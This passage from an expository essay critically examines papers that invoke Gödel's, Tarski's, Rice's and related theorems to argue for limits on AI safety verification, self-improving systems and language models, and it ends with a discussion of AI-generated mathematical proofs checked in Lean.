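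These theorems also concern methods that must work for every system. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. The search may take impossibly long, as it would for chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions by his figure. People have to verify the particular systems they run, so this practical difficulty, which does not come from Gödel's theorem or Tarski's, matters more than the impossibility of a universal method.

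He also claims that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after it modifies itself, unless it has stopped changing. He gets this by applying Rice's theorem to the property "safe after the change if and only if safe before it". But this property can be undecidable even when the question about known-safe systems is easy to answer. Suppose a program counts as safe exactly when it answers every question, and the modification replaces every program with one that never answers. Then a program known to be safe always becomes unsafe. The property is still undecidable, because no algorithm can tell in general which programs were safe before the change.

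A system can also keep changing and remain provably safe, for instance if every version has to pass its output through the same fixed filter. Gumbau Mezquita claims only that no algorithm can guarantee that self-modifying systems will stay safe, not that they are unsafe. His theorem supports this for a method that has to cover every system, but it does not rule out guarantees for individual systems.

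### Systems that keep growing

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) considers a series of AI systems in which each can solve every task the previous one could. The probability that a system solves a randomly chosen task therefore never decreases along the series. Because this probability cannot exceed 1, the gain from one system to the next must approach 0.

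This is a fact about any increasing sequence with an upper bound, and its proof does not use Gödel, Tarski or Löb. It does not imply an upper bound below 1. For example, in the sequence 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, …, the gains shrink while the systems come as close as we like to solving everything. The result also does not determine when the gains will become small.

The theorems in the title appear in a separate argument. Majumdar assumes that the reasoning of the nth system is a theory Tₙ that is consistent, effectively axiomatized and strong enough for arithmetic. Rosser's theorem then gives a sentence ρₙ that Tₙ neither proves nor refutes. The main conclusion, that every system leaves some task unsolved, uses only Rosser's theorem. Tarski's and Löb's theorems give more examples of what Tₙ cannot do.

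Even this conclusion does not quite follow. The nth system can solve tasks other than the sentences that Tₙ decides, and it might answer ρₙ correctly by some method other than a proof in Tₙ. If we count only proofs in Tₙ as solutions, the conclusion does follow, but it is then just Rosser's theorem. No particular sentence has to stay unsolved either, since the next theory can include ρₙ as an axiom.

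### Is a language model a theory?

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues for a limit on language models without using Gödel's theorem as a premise. He models a language model's parts as bidders in an auction who compete to shape the answer. Using results from economics and probability, he proves that if the parts compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can have four desirable properties at once. For example, the combined answer may be more confident than the parts justify. The answer may still be true, and the obstacle disappears if the parts do not compete. He compares his result to Gödel's theorem only as an analogy for future work.

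He contrasts his approach with a 2024 paper by Banerjee and colleagues. As he describes it, they use Gödel's theorem to argue that a language model cannot verify its answers because its training data are incomplete. But incomplete data leave out some facts, whereas Gödel's theorem is about theories, which are incomplete when there is a sentence they neither prove nor refute. We therefore need to ask whether a language model is a theory.

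The theorems arguably do limit AI. A language model is a program, so another program can give it every arithmetical sentence and list the ones it accepts. Those sentences and their logical consequences form an effectively axiomatized theory, by Craig's device. If this theory is consistent and contains Q, Gödel's theorem applies to it, even though the model contains nothing that looks like a list of axioms.

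However, a language model's answers may not form a consistent theory. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies an incompleteness result to language models, provided they are consistent and can encode their own expressions and state what they can derive. A model that accepts a sentence in one conversation and its negation in another is inconsistent, so the logical consequences of its answers include every sentence and Gödel's theorem does not apply. A model's answers also differ from a theory's theorems because the model can accept φ and φ → ψ but reject ψ, or withdraw an answer when someone rephrases the question.

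Tarski's theorem applies to an AI model whether or not the model's answers are consistent. Once the procedure for putting sentences to the model is fixed, including any random choices, there is an arithmetical formula τ(x) that means "the model accepts the sentence coded by x". Like any other formula of arithmetic, τ(x) misclassifies some sentence λ, so the model rejects a truth or accepts a falsehood.

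This too has little bearing on an ordinary language model, which can process only a limited amount of text at once. Only finitely many sentences fit within that limit, and for any finite set of sentences, some formula defines which are true. So the theorem does not rule out a model that correctly judges every sentence it can process, and λ would be too long for such a model. The theorem becomes relevant again if the model can use unlimited outside memory.

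The clearest case is a language model combined with a proof assistant that discards every proof it cannot verify. The pair produces only theorems of the proof assistant's logic. If that logic is consistent, the pair will never prove the logic's Gödel sentence, no matter how good the model becomes.

### What AI has proved

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026).

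A result with a correct Lean proof is a theorem of Lean's logic, so it is not one of the sentences that this logic leaves undecided. Such results, however many there are, do not conflict with Gödel's theorem, but they show how little we can infer from the theorem about what a machine can achieve in mathematics. Even Vassilev, who argues that some truths will always be beyond AI systems, says these systems may prove things no person has proved.

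Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and judge whether the result is new or important.

Mathematicians working from Lean's axioms cannot prove Lean's Gödel sentence either. They can adopt a stronger axiom, such as one asserting that a larger universe of sets exists, and give informal reasons for believing it. A language model can also propose such an axiom and argue for it. In either case, Lean can check what follows from the new axiom, but not whether the axiom is true.
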